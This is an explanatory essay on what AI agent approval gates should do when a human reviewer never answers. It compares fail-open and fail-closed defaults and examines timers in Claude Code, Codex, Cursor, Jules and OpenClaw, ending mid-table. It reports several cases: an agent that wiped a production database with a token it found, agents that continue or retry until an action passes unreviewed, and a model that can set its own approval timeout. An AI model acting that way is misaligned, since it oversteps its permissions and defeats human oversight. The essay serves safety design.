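# What an AI oversight system should do when the human reviewer never answers

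## What an unanswered approval request is, and what a system can do with it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or changing a file, and other software carries them out. Companies often let agents take harmless actions freely but require them to ask a person before taking risky ones. Sometimes the person never replies, so the system needs a rule for what to do next. If its designers don't choose one, the system still has a default, which may simply be to wait forever. Governments face the same problem when an office doesn't answer a builder's permit application and the law has to settle whether the builder may start.

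### One request, followed to its timeout

In a hypothetical case, an online shop runs an agent overnight to look after its servers. At 2:10 a.m. the agent finds a disk nearly full, mostly with an old database of past orders. At the current rate the disk will be full by 5:00, and the shop will stop taking orders. The agent proposes to delete the database. Deletions need the on-call engineer's approval, so the software holds the command and sends the engineer's phone a message with the database's name, the reason for deleting it, and buttons to approve or reject the request. The engineer is asleep, and at 2:40 the 30-minute limit passes without an answer.

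The point where the agent had to stop and ask is an *approval gate*. The engineer is the *reviewer*, who can approve or refuse. The shop is the *operator*, which runs the system, wants the work done and can change the settings. Often one person is both, as when a programmer works with a coding agent at home, so a reviewer who is tired of the questions can also turn them off. The half hour is the *timeout*, and when it ends at 2:40 the message becomes an *unanswered request*. A system with a *fail-open default* treats silence as approval and deletes the database, while one with a *fail-closed default* treats silence as refusal and keeps it.

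The harness, the program around the model that turns its replies into actions, enforces the gate. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) treats the model's reply as a request that the harness may refuse, so the rule for unanswered approval requests belongs in the harness, where the model can't change it.

In April 2026, a coding agent wiped the production database of the software company PocketOS in about nine seconds and caused 30 hours of disruption, according to its founder, Jeremy Crane, in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* reports that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's machine. It used the token to call a deletion command at Railway, the hosting company, and the command ran immediately. Railway later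 recovered the data. The incident gives an idea of the damage a wrong approval can do, though it doesn't test a rule for unanswered requests, because the agent didn't need approval to run the command.

### Six responses to silence

| Response at 2:40 | What happens to the shop's request |
|---|---|
| Proceed | The agent deletes the database. If somebody still needed it, the engineer finds out in the morning. |
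| Refuse | The harness closes the request and the database stays. The disk keeps filling. |
| Wait without limit | The request stays open. A yes at seven still works, two hours after the shop stopped taking orders. |
| Ask another reviewer | The message goes to a second engineer, with a new timeout. |
| Do a reversible part | The agent disconnects the database and schedules its deletion, so that people have two days to restore it. The space stays occupied until then. |
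| Take a safe fallback | The agent leaves the database alone and pauses the job that is filling the disk until a person responds. |

Designers disagree mostly about whether to refuse an unanswered request or keep waiting. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lists approval workflows without a timeout or a second person to ask among the common mistakes, because the agent stalls for as long as the reviewer is away. Yet waiting may well be the usual behaviour. Joshi could establish what five other harnesses do with an open request, and four of them wait without a limit. The count is rough because the notes behind it record no versions. Joshi thinks a running harness should never answer in the person's place, and a denial after a timeout does that. The most that Joshi's options for waiting add is a single reminder after a delay.

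El Bruno (2026), a developer who teaches Microsoft's agent tools in live coding sessions, takes the opposite view under the motto "Silence is not consent." In El Bruno's sample program, an agent asks to buy ten Microsoft shares in a simulated trade. The program prompts the user up to five times, allowing five seconds for each answer, and automatically denies the request after 25 seconds of silence. After a denial, it rejects every later request in the same task, so the model cannot ask again. The times are short because El Bruno wrote the sample for a demonstration. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company-wide agent rules, lets each organisation choose whether an action should "Terminate or Hold" after a timeout.

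The old database survives the night either way, but the rest of the work and the effect of a late approval differ. Waiting delays less work if the agent can get on with something else. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes an approval gate that gives the agent a reference number for the pending request and lets it turn to other tasks. The system stores a snapshot of the held action and, when approval comes, resumes from the same point with the same parameters. In *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer between agents and the systems they act on, approval only updates the system's record of the situation, and the system then checks the action again against its rules. Suppose a colleague connected a live service to the old database at six. Approving the 2:10 request at seven would delete data in use, and only a fresh check has a chance of catching that. The second check seems worth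 the trouble for an action nobody can undo.

Joshi warns that a refusal reading only "denied" invites the model to retry or find a workaround, and wants the message to identify who or what refused, including when nobody was there to answer.

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that deletions through its programming interface, like those on its dashboard, would stay undoable for 48 hours. If nobody objects in that time, the deletion becomes final, so this is in effect a fail-open default with a long timeout. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same idea for one tier of actions. Searches and calculations run freely, recoverable actions run while the user gets a notice and can undo them, and irreversible actions must wait for approval. The guide counts sending an email as recoverable, which seems generous, since a sent email can rarely be recalled. If the user does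 not respond to a request that must wait, the guide suggests notifying them again, going on with a safe default, or giving up gracefully.

AWS also uses the phrase "safe fallback", and says it typically means blocking the operation. A safe fallback is better kept distinct from blocking, because pausing the job would stop the shop's disk from filling, which blocking would not do. But pausing the job is also an action with its own consequences, and somebody must have authorised it in advance.

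### Why the reviewer is silent

At 2:40 the harness has one fact, that nobody pressed a button. The reasons behind it can be very different.

The reviewer may be asleep, on holiday, or no longer with the company. Their silence then carries no information about the deletion, and the obvious remedy is to ask somebody else. In some cases there was never a reviewer, because a schedule or another program started the work. As Joshi points out, a request made to nobody waits forever, so a harness should refuse at once when no person's message started the work. This test can become inaccurate during a long job, because someone who starts it at six in the evening and goes home still counts as present at midnight.

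An overloaded reviewer is present but may have sixty other requests open. A reminder only lengthens the queue, and a second reviewer helps only if that person has time. Public authorities face the same problem. Italian respondents to ACA-Europe's *The judge and inert administration* (2023), a questionnaire for a seminar of Europe's supreme administrative courts, described missed deadlines as common. They attributed them to too few staff, poor organisation, and time limits too short for complicated cases, none of which depends on the merits of the application.

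The reviewer may also have read the request and chosen not to act, perhaps because of doubts, or in the hope that a colleague will take responsibility. This kind of silence is some evidence that the answer is no. If the system then asks another reviewer, it may get an approval that the first was deliberately withholding. Deliberate silence can also mean yes, provided everybody knows the rule beforehand. NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe adopt some texts this way, by circulating a draft with a deadline and treating it as adopted unless a member objects by then. The delegates have usually negotiated the text already and know what their silence will mean, whereas the sleeping engineer has not agreed to any such rule.

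### Permission and preference

Agents also ask questions about preferences rather than permission, such as "Do you want the report as a table or a chart?" If the user does not answer, the agent can pick one, mention the choice and change it later, because the user has already authorised the report. "May I delete this database?" is a request for permission, and the agent does not have that permission just because it can make a sensible guess at what the engineer would say.

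An approval request can be worded as a clarifying question, and both can appear in the same window. "Shall I delete the old database now or after the backup?" offers two options, but both end in deletion. A rule that lets an agent choose for itself when the user is slow to answer is reasonable for the question about the chart. Here, the same rule would let the agent delete the database without approval, which makes it a fail-open default even if no one intended one.

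### When the law supplies the answer

Administrative law calls the two defaults *deemed approval*, which grants an application if the authority does not decide in time, and *deemed refusal*, which rejects it. Many countries use both. According to ACA-Europe, Italy makes approval the general rule, with 30 days as the standard period, and excludes fields such as the environment, cultural heritage, public safety, health and immigration. A request to see official documents counts as refused after 30 days of silence. Italian law also has a third category, in which silence is a breach of the authority's duty to decide and counts as neither approval nor refusal. An official who neither acts nor explains the delay within 30 days of a written request can face a fine or up to a year in prison.

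Deemed approval exists mainly to spare applicants the wait. Poland introduced it for selected matters because waiting for a formal decision held up investments even in simple cases, according to gov.pl's *Silent approval procedure*. Deemed approval also limits what the authority can decide after the deadline. An Italian authority that then wants to refuse must first annul the approval its silence created, and the European e-Justice Portal describes a Spanish rule under which a late decision must confirm the approval.

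Deemed refusal is usually meant to help the applicant by giving them something to appeal against. Planning Portal's *What to do if your application is refused or delayed* tells applicants in the English planning system that they can appeal if the local authority has not decided within eight weeks, unless they agreed to an extension. The government's guidance *Determining a planning application* measures the quality of an authority's decisions partly by how many are overturned on appeal, including deemed refusals, so an authority's silence can count against it. A coding agent whose request has timed out normally cannot appeal. It can ask the same reviewer again or go without what it requested.

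### Where "deny by default" comes from

Software engineers who treat silence as no are following an old rule of computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists "fail-safe defaults" as one of eight design principles. In a computer, the safe default is generally no access, and the system must specifically grant whatever it allows. A textbook by Smith calls a narrower version of this principle "deny by default". A good practical argument for the principle is that users who are wrongly denied access complain, so the mistake gets noticed, whereas users who are wrongly given access seldom report it.

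The principle was about access that no rule grants. The shop's request is a little different, because a rule does cover it (ask the engineer) but the engineer has not answered. Applying the principle here makes sense as long as refusing is harmless. Refusing a stranger who tries to open a file nearly always is, but refusing a request when a disk is about to fill may not be.

The word "fail-safe" obscures this difficulty, and people who fit locks use it in the opposite sense. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin for the US National Institutes of Health's buildings, defines a fail-safe lock as one that unlocks when the power fails and a "fail secure" lock as one that stays shut. Safe means open on an emergency exit, where the danger is that people cannot get out, but shut on a bank vault, where the danger is that someone gets in. The NIH wants fail-secure locks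 on doors to high-value and hazardous areas, provided people can still leave. iDigHardware's *Fail Safe vs Fail Secure* (2012) explains that an electric strike, the powered catch in the frame, must be fail secure on a fire door because the door has to stay latched to hold back a fire. People inside can still get out by pushing the bar. "Fail-open" and "fail-closed" are clearer terms because they describe only what happens to the action, not whether that outcome is safe.

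### What the cases have to settle

A fail-closed gate protects the database only while the gate is in place and somebody reads the requests. *Rubber-stamping* is approval without a real review, and AWS expects it wherever every action is sent to a person for approval. *Bypass* means switching the gate off, or setting rules so broad that it no longer requests approval. This is why AWS warns against "wildcard" grants, which approve all future operations of one type. Some products offer bypass as a setting. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the permission levels of the coding agent Claude Code, which range from asking about everything dangerous to bypassPermissions, a mode with no gates. Joshi reports one case of harmless requests pushing people towards a more permissive mode. These observations come from people who build such systems, and they don't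 include counts.

Permit offices, drug regulators, hospitals and factories have lived with one default or the other for much longer, and their experience bears on three questions:

1. Which default does less harm, given what a wrong yes and a wrong no each cost?
2. How does each default change the behaviour of reviewers, who may hurry, stall or stop reading, and of applicants, who may learn to use the deadline?
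3. Do fail-closed gates go on producing real reviews, or do they end in rubber-stamping and bypass?

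## The costs of treating silence as yes or as no

Which default does less harm depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that an unanswered action is harmful, H the harm if it runs, and B the benefit lost if a good action stays blocked. A fail-open default costs pH on average. A fail-closed default loses B whenever the action was good, so it costs (1 − p)B on average. Fail-open is therefore cheaper only when

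pH < (1 − p)B.

Suppose that 1% of unanswered actions are harmful and that blocking a good one loses $50.

| Harm if a bad action runs (H) | Average cost of fail-open | Average cost of fail-closed | Cheaper default |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $100 | $49.50 | Fail-closed |
| $4,950 | $49.50 | $49.50 | Neither |
| $1,000 | $10 | $49.50 | Fail-open |

If 1% of actions are harmful, treating silence as yes costs the same as treating it as no when one harmful action does as much damage as blocking 99 good ones. More generally, treating silence as yes is cheaper when p, the share of actions that are harmful, is below B/(B + H), where B is the cost of blocking a good action and H is the cost of allowing a harmful one. This threshold is about 0.5% when H is $10,000 and 4.8% when H is $1,000. An operator only needs to know whether p is above or below it.

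An undo window like Railway's lowers H. If a wrong deletion costs $10,000 but people notice and reverse nine in ten at no cost, the average harm falls to $1,000, and fail-open becomes the cheaper default. A safe fallback, such as pausing the job that was filling the online shop's disk, lowers B.

The formula treats a refusal as final, although an engineer who wakes at seven can approve a new request and recover part of B. It also uses averages, which are a poor guide for a firm that would go bankrupt if it lost one database.

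It is also hard to agree on how much worse one mistake is than the other, and on which actions are safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested an automatic guard that decides which of a coding agent's actions need a person's approval. Turan chose to count letting the most dangerous actions through as 50 times worse than asking about a safe one. With that ratio, the best policy on 125 deliberately difficult actions was to ask about almost everything, though Turan acknowledges that a lower ratio would change the result. Three simulated reviewers, all language models with different instructions, also disagreed about which actions were safe. The "pragmatic" reviewer labelled 87 of the 125 safe, while the "cautious" one labelled 45 safe.

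### Unanswered requests differ from the rest

In the formula, p is the share of unanswered requests that are harmful. It may be higher than the share of all requests in the operator's logs, because hard cases tend to wait longest. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. The reviewer quickly answers 900 clear ones, including two of the harmful ones, and puzzles over the other 100 until they time out. Eight of those 100 are harmful, so p is 8%. If H is $1,000, fail-open costs $80 per unanswered request and fail-closed costs $46. An operator that used the overall rate of 1% as p would have chosen fail-open, the more expensive default.

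*The Downside of Deadlines* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2009) gives a formal reason to expect this. In its model, a regulator, such as a drug agency, watches evidence about a case come in and approves the case once its estimated value passes a threshold. Good cases tend to pass early. The cases still open at the deadline are the ones the regulator has not yet found convincing, and a fail-open default would approve them.

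Selection can also make the unanswered requests safer than average, if harmful requests are easy to recognise and the reviewer refuses them at once. Requests that arrive while the reviewer is asleep may also differ from daytime ones. The most practical way to estimate p is probably to have somebody read a sample of the timed-out requests afterwards.

Even a careful estimate can go out of date, because requesters influence which requests go unanswered. If silence counts as approval, someone with a doubtful request has a reason to send it late on a Friday or bury it among many harmless ones. An agent can produce the same effect without planning to. If it keeps retrying a refused action, an attempt will eventually arrive when nobody is there to review it and be approved by default.

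### More requests than anyone can read

Reviewers sometimes don't answer because they get more requests than they have time to read. Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes to read a request properly and can handle 20 an hour, but 30 arrive. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on institutions that receive large numbers of AI-written submissions, defines the share that reviewers can cover as their available time divided by the time the work needs. In this example, that is 60 minutes divided by 90, or two thirds. At least a third of the requests will never get a proper answer, and more if the reviewer takes a break.

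A longer timeout doesn't change the share of requests decided by default. If the reviewer starts with an empty queue and always takes the oldest request first, requests begin to time out after an hour and a half with a 30-minute timeout, and after twelve hours with a four-hour timeout. From then on, ten requests an hour are decided by default in either case, but with the longer timeout the other 20 wait almost four hours for an answer instead of almost half an hour.

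A longer timeout helps with a temporary rush. If 30 requests arrive at nine o'clock and no more come that morning, a 30-minute timeout leaves 20 of them unanswered, but a two-hour timeout lets the reviewer answer them all by half past ten. A longer timeout also covers a lunch break or a night's sleep, provided the work can wait and the reviewer has enough spare time afterwards to catch up.

For a lasting overload, the operator has to add reviewers or reduce the number of requests. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, notes that in any queue, reordering requests cannot stop the backlog from growing if demand stays above capacity. The cost formula gives an idea of what extra capacity is worth. With H at $10,000 and the other figures as before, ten unanswered requests an hour cost $495 under a fail-closed default and $1,000 under a fail-open one, so a second reviewer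 is worth hiring if they cost less than that an hour.

The order in which the reviewer reads requests still matters in the meantime, because it determines which ones go unanswered and get the default. If silence means yes, the reviewer should read the most dangerous requests first and let the safest ones time out. If silence means no, unread requests don't run, so the reviewer should start with those whose delay would do the most harm.

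*ZeroGate* would never count an expired request as approval. That is stricter than the formula, which favours fail-open when the possible harm is small. The disagreement may matter less than it seems, since an action safe enough to run unread hardly needs an approval request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed that maximum, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. If 12 of the 30 hourly requests were harmless enough to need no approval, the reviewer could read the other 18 with a few minutes left in the hour.

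### Reviewers who read less

The example so far assumes that the reviewer spends three minutes on every request, however long the queue. A real reviewer can clear the queue by spending two minutes on each request instead. Requests then stop timing out, and the approval log looks better than before, even though each request gets a minute less of the reviewer's time.

The effect on safety depends on whether the system treats silence as yes or as no. Suppose 30 of 3,000 requests are harmful, and the reviewer catches 90% of those when spending three minutes on each request but only 60% when spending two. For simplicity, assume the reviewer never refuses a harmless request.

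| Reviewer | Default | Harmful actions that run | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 2,000 carefully | Fail-closed | 2 | 990 |
| Reads 2,000 carefully | Fail-open | 12 | 0 |
| Reads all 3,000 quickly | Either | 12 | 0 |

Under the fail-closed default, hurrying lets through six times as many harmful actions, because the reviewer approves requests that silence would have blocked, while under the fail-open default it makes no difference in this example. Rubber-stamping therefore does more harm under the fail-closed default, and the 990 blocked actions give people a strong motive for it. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes a similar pressure on the reviewer, in which every extra minute spent checking one item delays everything behind it, so careful reading causes more total delay as the queue grows.

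Tiredness can have the same effect as haste. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. The guard let through 57% of the dangerous actions when it sent all 125 actions to the reviewer, but 42% when it sent 64% of the actions and let the rest run. Both figures are high because the actions were chosen to be difficult. The result also depends on the assumed rate of tiring, which Turan did not measure in people, so it shows that sending fewer requests can be safer but does not establish how many to send.

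The default may also change how reviewers behave. If silence counts as no, a reviewer can refuse a request without giving a reason by ignoring it. If silence counts as yes, a reviewer who ignores a request may be blamed for whatever follows, and may protect themselves by refusing everything they haven't had time to read. Applicants would then get much the same result as if silence counted as no.

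### What deadlines do to an agency

The best-developed theory of how officials respond to time limits comes from US administrative law. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) argues that Congress has less expertise than the agencies it instructs, so it can rarely dictate the content of a decision in advance but can easily set the date. The paper predicts that a deadline will speed up the decision, but that an agency with limited staff will move people to it from work without a deadline. The hurried decision may also be worse. The agency may also switch to a quicker procedure, such as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has had the usual chance to comment.

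Data on federal rulemaking show that deadlines speed agencies up, but modestly. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) reports that the average gain in these data was around 100 days. Agencies finished more than a year after the deadline on average. The data also show a link between deadlines and interim final rules.

A timeout on only one kind of request can draw reviewers away from the others, and this is easy to overlook. Suppose an operator gives deletion requests a 30-minute limit and lets spending requests wait indefinitely. The reviewer will probably handle deletions first. The deletion queue then looks well run, while spending requests pile up in a queue that nobody is measuring.

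These findings apply only partly to defaults, because most of the deadlines set no automatic outcome if the agency failed to act. An agency that missed one risked a lawsuit, and a court could order it to act. Wu describes a harsher type, the "hammer provision", whose consequence takes effect without a court. A 1984 hazardous-waste law banned certain disposal methods if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not issued rules on them in time, much like a fail-closed default. A 1990 food-labelling law resembled a fail-open default, because the Food and Drug Administration's proposed rules would become final if it missed its deadline.

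Wu thinks that penalties work best against an agency that is shirking, and only if it has enough resources or Congress accepts that other work will suffer. Similarly, a deadline can give an idle reviewer a reason to read, but it doesn't give an overloaded reviewer more time. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required agencies to write more than 400 rules within a year. By May 2023 they had written 224, some of them not yet final.

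Carpenter and Grimmer model the loss of quality more exactly by adding a bonus that the regulator receives for approving a case before the deadline. The bonus lowers the amount of evidence the regulator demands, so approvals come sooner and more of them are wrong. Once the deadline has passed, the evidence required jumps back up and approvals stop for a while. In their simulations, the rate of wrong approvals hardly changed while the bonus was small, then rose steeply over a narrow range. Someone who tested a small bonus could easily conclude that a larger one would also be harmless.

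The regulator in this model can only approve or keep waiting, and gets no reward for a prompt refusal. The model is therefore a good description of a reviewer whose manager wants quick approvals, but a weaker one of an official who can meet the deadline by refusing. *Deadlines, Workflows, Task Sorting, and Work Quality* provides separate evidence that time limits affect the quality of work, finding that patent filings completed at month-ends were of lower quality.

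### Requesters who send more

If a requester doubles the number of hourly requests from 30 to 60, the reviewer still reads 20. Under a fail-open default, the number of actions that run unread rises from 10 to 40. Under a fail-closed default, the extra requests don't increase total approvals, but they can still benefit the sender, because someone who sends half the requests in a shared queue will get about half the reviewer's time, leaving less for everyone else.

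AI makes it easier to send more. Naito reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito mainly argues that limiting how much each person can submit can work for longer than adding capacity, because a limit acts on the growth itself. If the work grows by 30% a year, a one-time doubling of capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years. The calculation assumes steady growth, and Naito has not fitted the model to any real institution. The argument also applies best where anybody may submit, since a company that runs its own agents can tell them to ask less often or run fewer of them.

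### Operators who switch the gate off

An operator may not bear all the harm that a gate prevents. In the earlier example of 30 requests an hour, the reviewer judges 20 without error and the gate blocks the other ten by default. The gate costs the operator $495 an hour in lost work, plus the reviewer's pay. Without it, harmful actions that each cause $10,000 of damage would cause an average of $3,000 of damage an hour. If customers bear nine tenths of that, the operator's share is $300. Bypassing the gate then saves the operator at least $195 an hour and costs its customers $2,700.

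Even an operator who bears all the consequences may tire of the interruptions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports it examined. The users in those 80 reports would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session.

A gate's protection depends on how many people keep it on as well as on how well it works. Suppose 1,000 harmful actions are spread evenly over all the users of a coding agent. A strict, fail-closed gate stops 90% of the harmful actions it handles, but 60% of users bypass it, so it stops 360. A weaker gate that asks only about the worst actions stops 60% of the harmful actions it handles, but only 10% of users bypass it, so it stops 540. The strict gate would stop more than the weaker one only if fewer than 40% of users bypassed it.

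The example is too pessimistic because it treats a bypassed gate as no protection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. Some of these users would presumably stop a harmful action that the gate no longer catches.

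The assumption that harmful actions are spread evenly across users matters more. If the 60% who bypass the strict gate mostly do harmless work and account for only a fifth of the harmful actions, the gate still stops 720 harmful actions. If the 10% who switch off the weaker gate run the riskiest jobs and account for half of the harmful actions, that gate stops only 300. A bypass rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the people who bypass the gate use the agent for.

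## Coding agents that carry on when the user does not reply

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a tool called AskUserQuestion for choices that the agent can't settle from its instructions. The agent stops work and shows the user a question with a few possible answers. In July 2026 Anthropic put a timer on these questions without announcing it, then made the timer optional two days later. Some users treated the questions as an approval gate, though Anthropic had never meant them to be one, and the timer made that gate fail open by default, so the agent continued if the user didn't reply.

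### Claude Code's 60-second timer

Suppose a developer has allowed Claude Code to deploy a website without asking permission each time. The agent finishes a change and asks whether to send it to staging, a private copy for testing, or to production, the site that customers use, but the developer is away from the computer. In version 2.1.198, which Anthropic released on 1 July, the question closed after 60 seconds and the agent continued without an answer. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, shows a real session in which the agent noted that the user had stepped away and then announced its plan.

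The tool's message to the model ended with "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far", according to nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*. The countdown appeared only in the last 20 of the 60 seconds, so until then the question appeared to have no time limit. If a user had answered part of a longer question and then left, the tool submitted the partial answer and the model guessed the rest.

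The article's title is misleading, because the timer didn't apply when Claude Code asked for permission to run a command. But the developer in the example had already allowed deployments, so the question about staging was the last chance to keep a bad version off the live site. As nocode.tech points out, people who had turned permission prompts off were in the same position.

Answering before the timer ran out was also hard for anyone running several agents, a problem Alders raises. If three agents ask a question at once and each answer takes 40 seconds, the user answers only the first in time.

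Anthropic left the timer out of the release notes. On 2 July a user, Aleksey Nogin, reported it on the project's public issue tracker, and within an hour another user had posted an undocumented setting that controlled it. Version 2.1.199 came out the same day with 24 listed changes, none of them about the timer. On 3 July version 2.1.200 reversed the behaviour, and Anthropic's release note said that questions would "no longer auto-continue by default" and that users could opt into a timeout. Nogin's report drew 384 thumbs-up and 143 comments, so plenty of people objected, but these counts don't measure how many users lost work. Claude Code itself compiled most of this timeline for Alders, who advises readers to check anything they rely on.

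Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who made the question tool and added the timer, explained on the forum Hacker News that users had complained about questions unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and that feedback on the timer inside Anthropic had been good. Thariq apologised and agreed that the timer should have been opt-in and in the release notes. Thariq had not really intended the tool as a safety gate, but acknowledged that it "has evolved in that direction for some users." One user agreed that the blocking was a real problem, having left a project to run for hours and come back to find that Claude had stopped early on to ask something. Another pointed out that the questions also gave users a last chance to catch prompt injection, in which text planted in a file or web page tricks the agent into following an attacker's instructions.

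The case for a timer is strongest when a wrong guess is easy to undo. Suppose a user leaves an eight-hour job running overnight and the agent asks a question after 20 minutes. Waiting for an answer wastes the other seven hours and 40 minutes, all of which a correct guess would save. If the question is about the layout of a page, guessing may still be worthwhile, because a wrong guess loses only the computing cost and some time spent sorting out the result. But if the question is about production, a wrong guess leaves customers with a broken site.

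AskUserQuestion is difficult to handle because the model uses it to ask for both preferences and permission. The model writes the question and the options, so the harness can't easily distinguish the two kinds of request, and a single timer applies to both.

### The timer after the reversal

The timer still exists as a setting. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, lists its values as 60 seconds, five minutes, ten minutes and "never", which is the default. Claude Code reads it only from a user's personal settings, so a project's shared settings can't turn the timer on for everyone who works on the same code, or keep it off.

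According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026), the timer, for users who opt in, submits whichever option is currently selected, or none, and does not default to the one marked "Recommended". A user who selects "production" and then leaves to check that choice may return to find that the dialog has submitted it.

Setting the timer to "never" may not always be enough. *askUserQuestionTimeout が効かない／効きすぎるときの見分け方* (claudehowto, 2026), a Japanese troubleshooting post, relays two reports of the setting failing. In one, the agent carried on after 200 seconds although the settings screen showed "never". In the other, it kept waiting although the user had chosen 60 seconds. The first user's system also contained the old undocumented setting, with a value of 200,000 milliseconds, or exactly 200 seconds. nocode.tech had warned in July that the old setting still overrode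 the new one. This probably explains the first report, although claudehowto thinks the evidence is too thin to establish a cause. An operator who wants questions to wait should check the settings screen and also leave a question unanswered as a test.

### Codex, Cursor and Jules

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a question timer, and the model helps to decide whether it runs. When Codex asks a question, the request can include an optional field that sets how long the program must wait before it may settle the question without the user. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026) describes a 60-second countdown on questions in Codex's planning mode, after which Codex selects an answer. Mercer is a pen name used by Aident, a company that sells tools for agents. On 31 July 2026, a request for a setting to turn the timer off was still open on OpenAI's issue tracker. A user replying to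 Thariq said that OpenAI had refused to add this setting, and that some customers had modified Codex's open-source code to turn the timer off themselves.

Mercer suggests two remedies. The first is a standing instruction telling the model to leave the field out, which works for some users but not others. The second is a small script that deletes the field before the question reaches the program that would act on it. The script is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Letting the model set the time limit weakens any approval gate, since the agent asking to continue can also set how long the person has to object.

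Cursor, an AI code editor, has told its agents that users declined to answer questions when the time limit had simply run out. In the forum thread *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a user describes an agent that asked up to ten questions at once, some of which needed research. When time ran out, the agent went ahead and the user lost the answers already typed. A Cursor employee confirmed that users couldn't change the timeout and that Cursor reported it to the model as a skip. The employee defended this as the best default for most users and suggested sending late answers as an ordinary message. Cursor may have changed this since, because a reply to the June 2026 bug report *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* began with "good news" about the automatic skip.

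The bug report *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* describes a tool that sent the model the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have" when the user had not replied. The delay before the message ranged from about 44 seconds to about three hours and did not depend on whether the user was active or the computer was asleep. Users can't plan around a limit that varies this much, as they could with a known limit of ten minutes.

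Cursor makes the opposite mistake, counting silence as a no, when an agent asks to change mode. In *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a user had told the agent to work in plan mode, where it writes a plan before changing any code, and then switched to another window. The agent had to ask before entering plan mode. Such requests expire after 15 seconds, and if Cursor isn't the active window at the time, it reports to the agent that the user rejected the change. This blocked the cautious step and left the agent in a mode where it could start editing without a plan. A fail-closed default would have to block editing until the user answered.

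Cursor's staff suggest selecting plan mode before sending the instruction, so the agent doesn't need to request the change. They also mention a setting that approves every mode change automatically, but this would also let an agent leave plan mode without asking.

Google's coding agent, Jules, shows the user a plan before it writes any code. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* says that if users navigate away, Jules will eventually approve the plan on a timer, "So there is no need to babysit." Users can read about this fail-open default in advance, although Google doesn't say how long the timer runs. Jules works on a copy of the code in a virtual machine, which limits the immediate damage a bad plan can do.

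In January 2026 Google added a second agent that criticises and improves any plan no person has to review. *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5% reduction in the rate of failed tasks. Google gives no starting rate, but if 20 tasks in 100 had failed before, about 18 would fail now. The figure also doesn't measure how often tasks cause harm. The critic can catch a plan that would break the login page, but it can't detect that the user no longer wants the page replaced.

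Google's figure compares plans with and without the critic, so it doesn't show whether plans approved by the timer turn out worse than plans approved by people. None of these companies has published how often its agents cause harm under different timeout rules. For now, the choice between a 60-second timer and an indefinite wait is based on complaints, individual incidents and general reasoning about the drawbacks of each.

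### Agents that refuse or keep waiting

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, has a setting called askFallback for when a command needs approval but the agent can't reach any screen on which to ask. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* gives the default as "deny", so OpenClaw blocks a command that isn't on its approved list if the approval app is closed. The other values allow either the listed commands or every command. The setting doesn't cover requests that a person sees but doesn't answer. For approvals of some delegated work, OpenClaw allows a ten-minute window.

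OpenClaw also tries to stop an old approval from covering something new. It stores the exact command, the folder it would run in and, where possible, the script file involved. If the script changes after the approval but before the run, OpenClaw refuses to run it. This protection matters more the longer a request stays open, because more can change in that time. OpenClaw doesn't track every file a command might load, so it can miss some changes.

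Other companies use Anthropic's developer kit to build Claude into their own programs. When the agent needs permission or an answer to a question, the kit calls a function in the company's program and pauses until the function returns a reply. According to Anthropic's guide to the kit, the function "can stay pending indefinitely." If the reply may take days, the program can save the session, shut down and resume later. A company that wants to treat silence as a refusal has to write its own timer. In the guide's sample program, any typed reply other than "y" counts as a refusal, but the agent keeps waiting if the user types nothing.

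Claude Code has since added a setting that denies any action that would otherwise wait for permission and lets the agent continue with the rest of its work. The setting, listed in the changelog as added on 6 November (Anthropic, 2026), suits jobs that run overnight with nobody there to ask.

Three days earlier, Anthropic had addressed crashes in the small programs that developers can use to check each action before it runs. Developers can now specify that a crash blocks the action instead of letting it through. On 9 November, Anthropic also made the developer kit reject answers to questions that carried an undocumented timeout field. Both changes make it harder for an action to go ahead without an answer from a person or a check.

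El Bruno's sample program for Microsoft's agent tools refuses a share purchase if the user cancels or doesn't answer within 25 seconds, or if the program can't read the keyboard. One denial also blocks every later request in the task. That makes sense after an explicit no, but the rule also applies after a timeout, so a user who was away for half a minute comes back to find the later requests refused too.

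| System | What is waiting | Result of silence |
|---|---|---|
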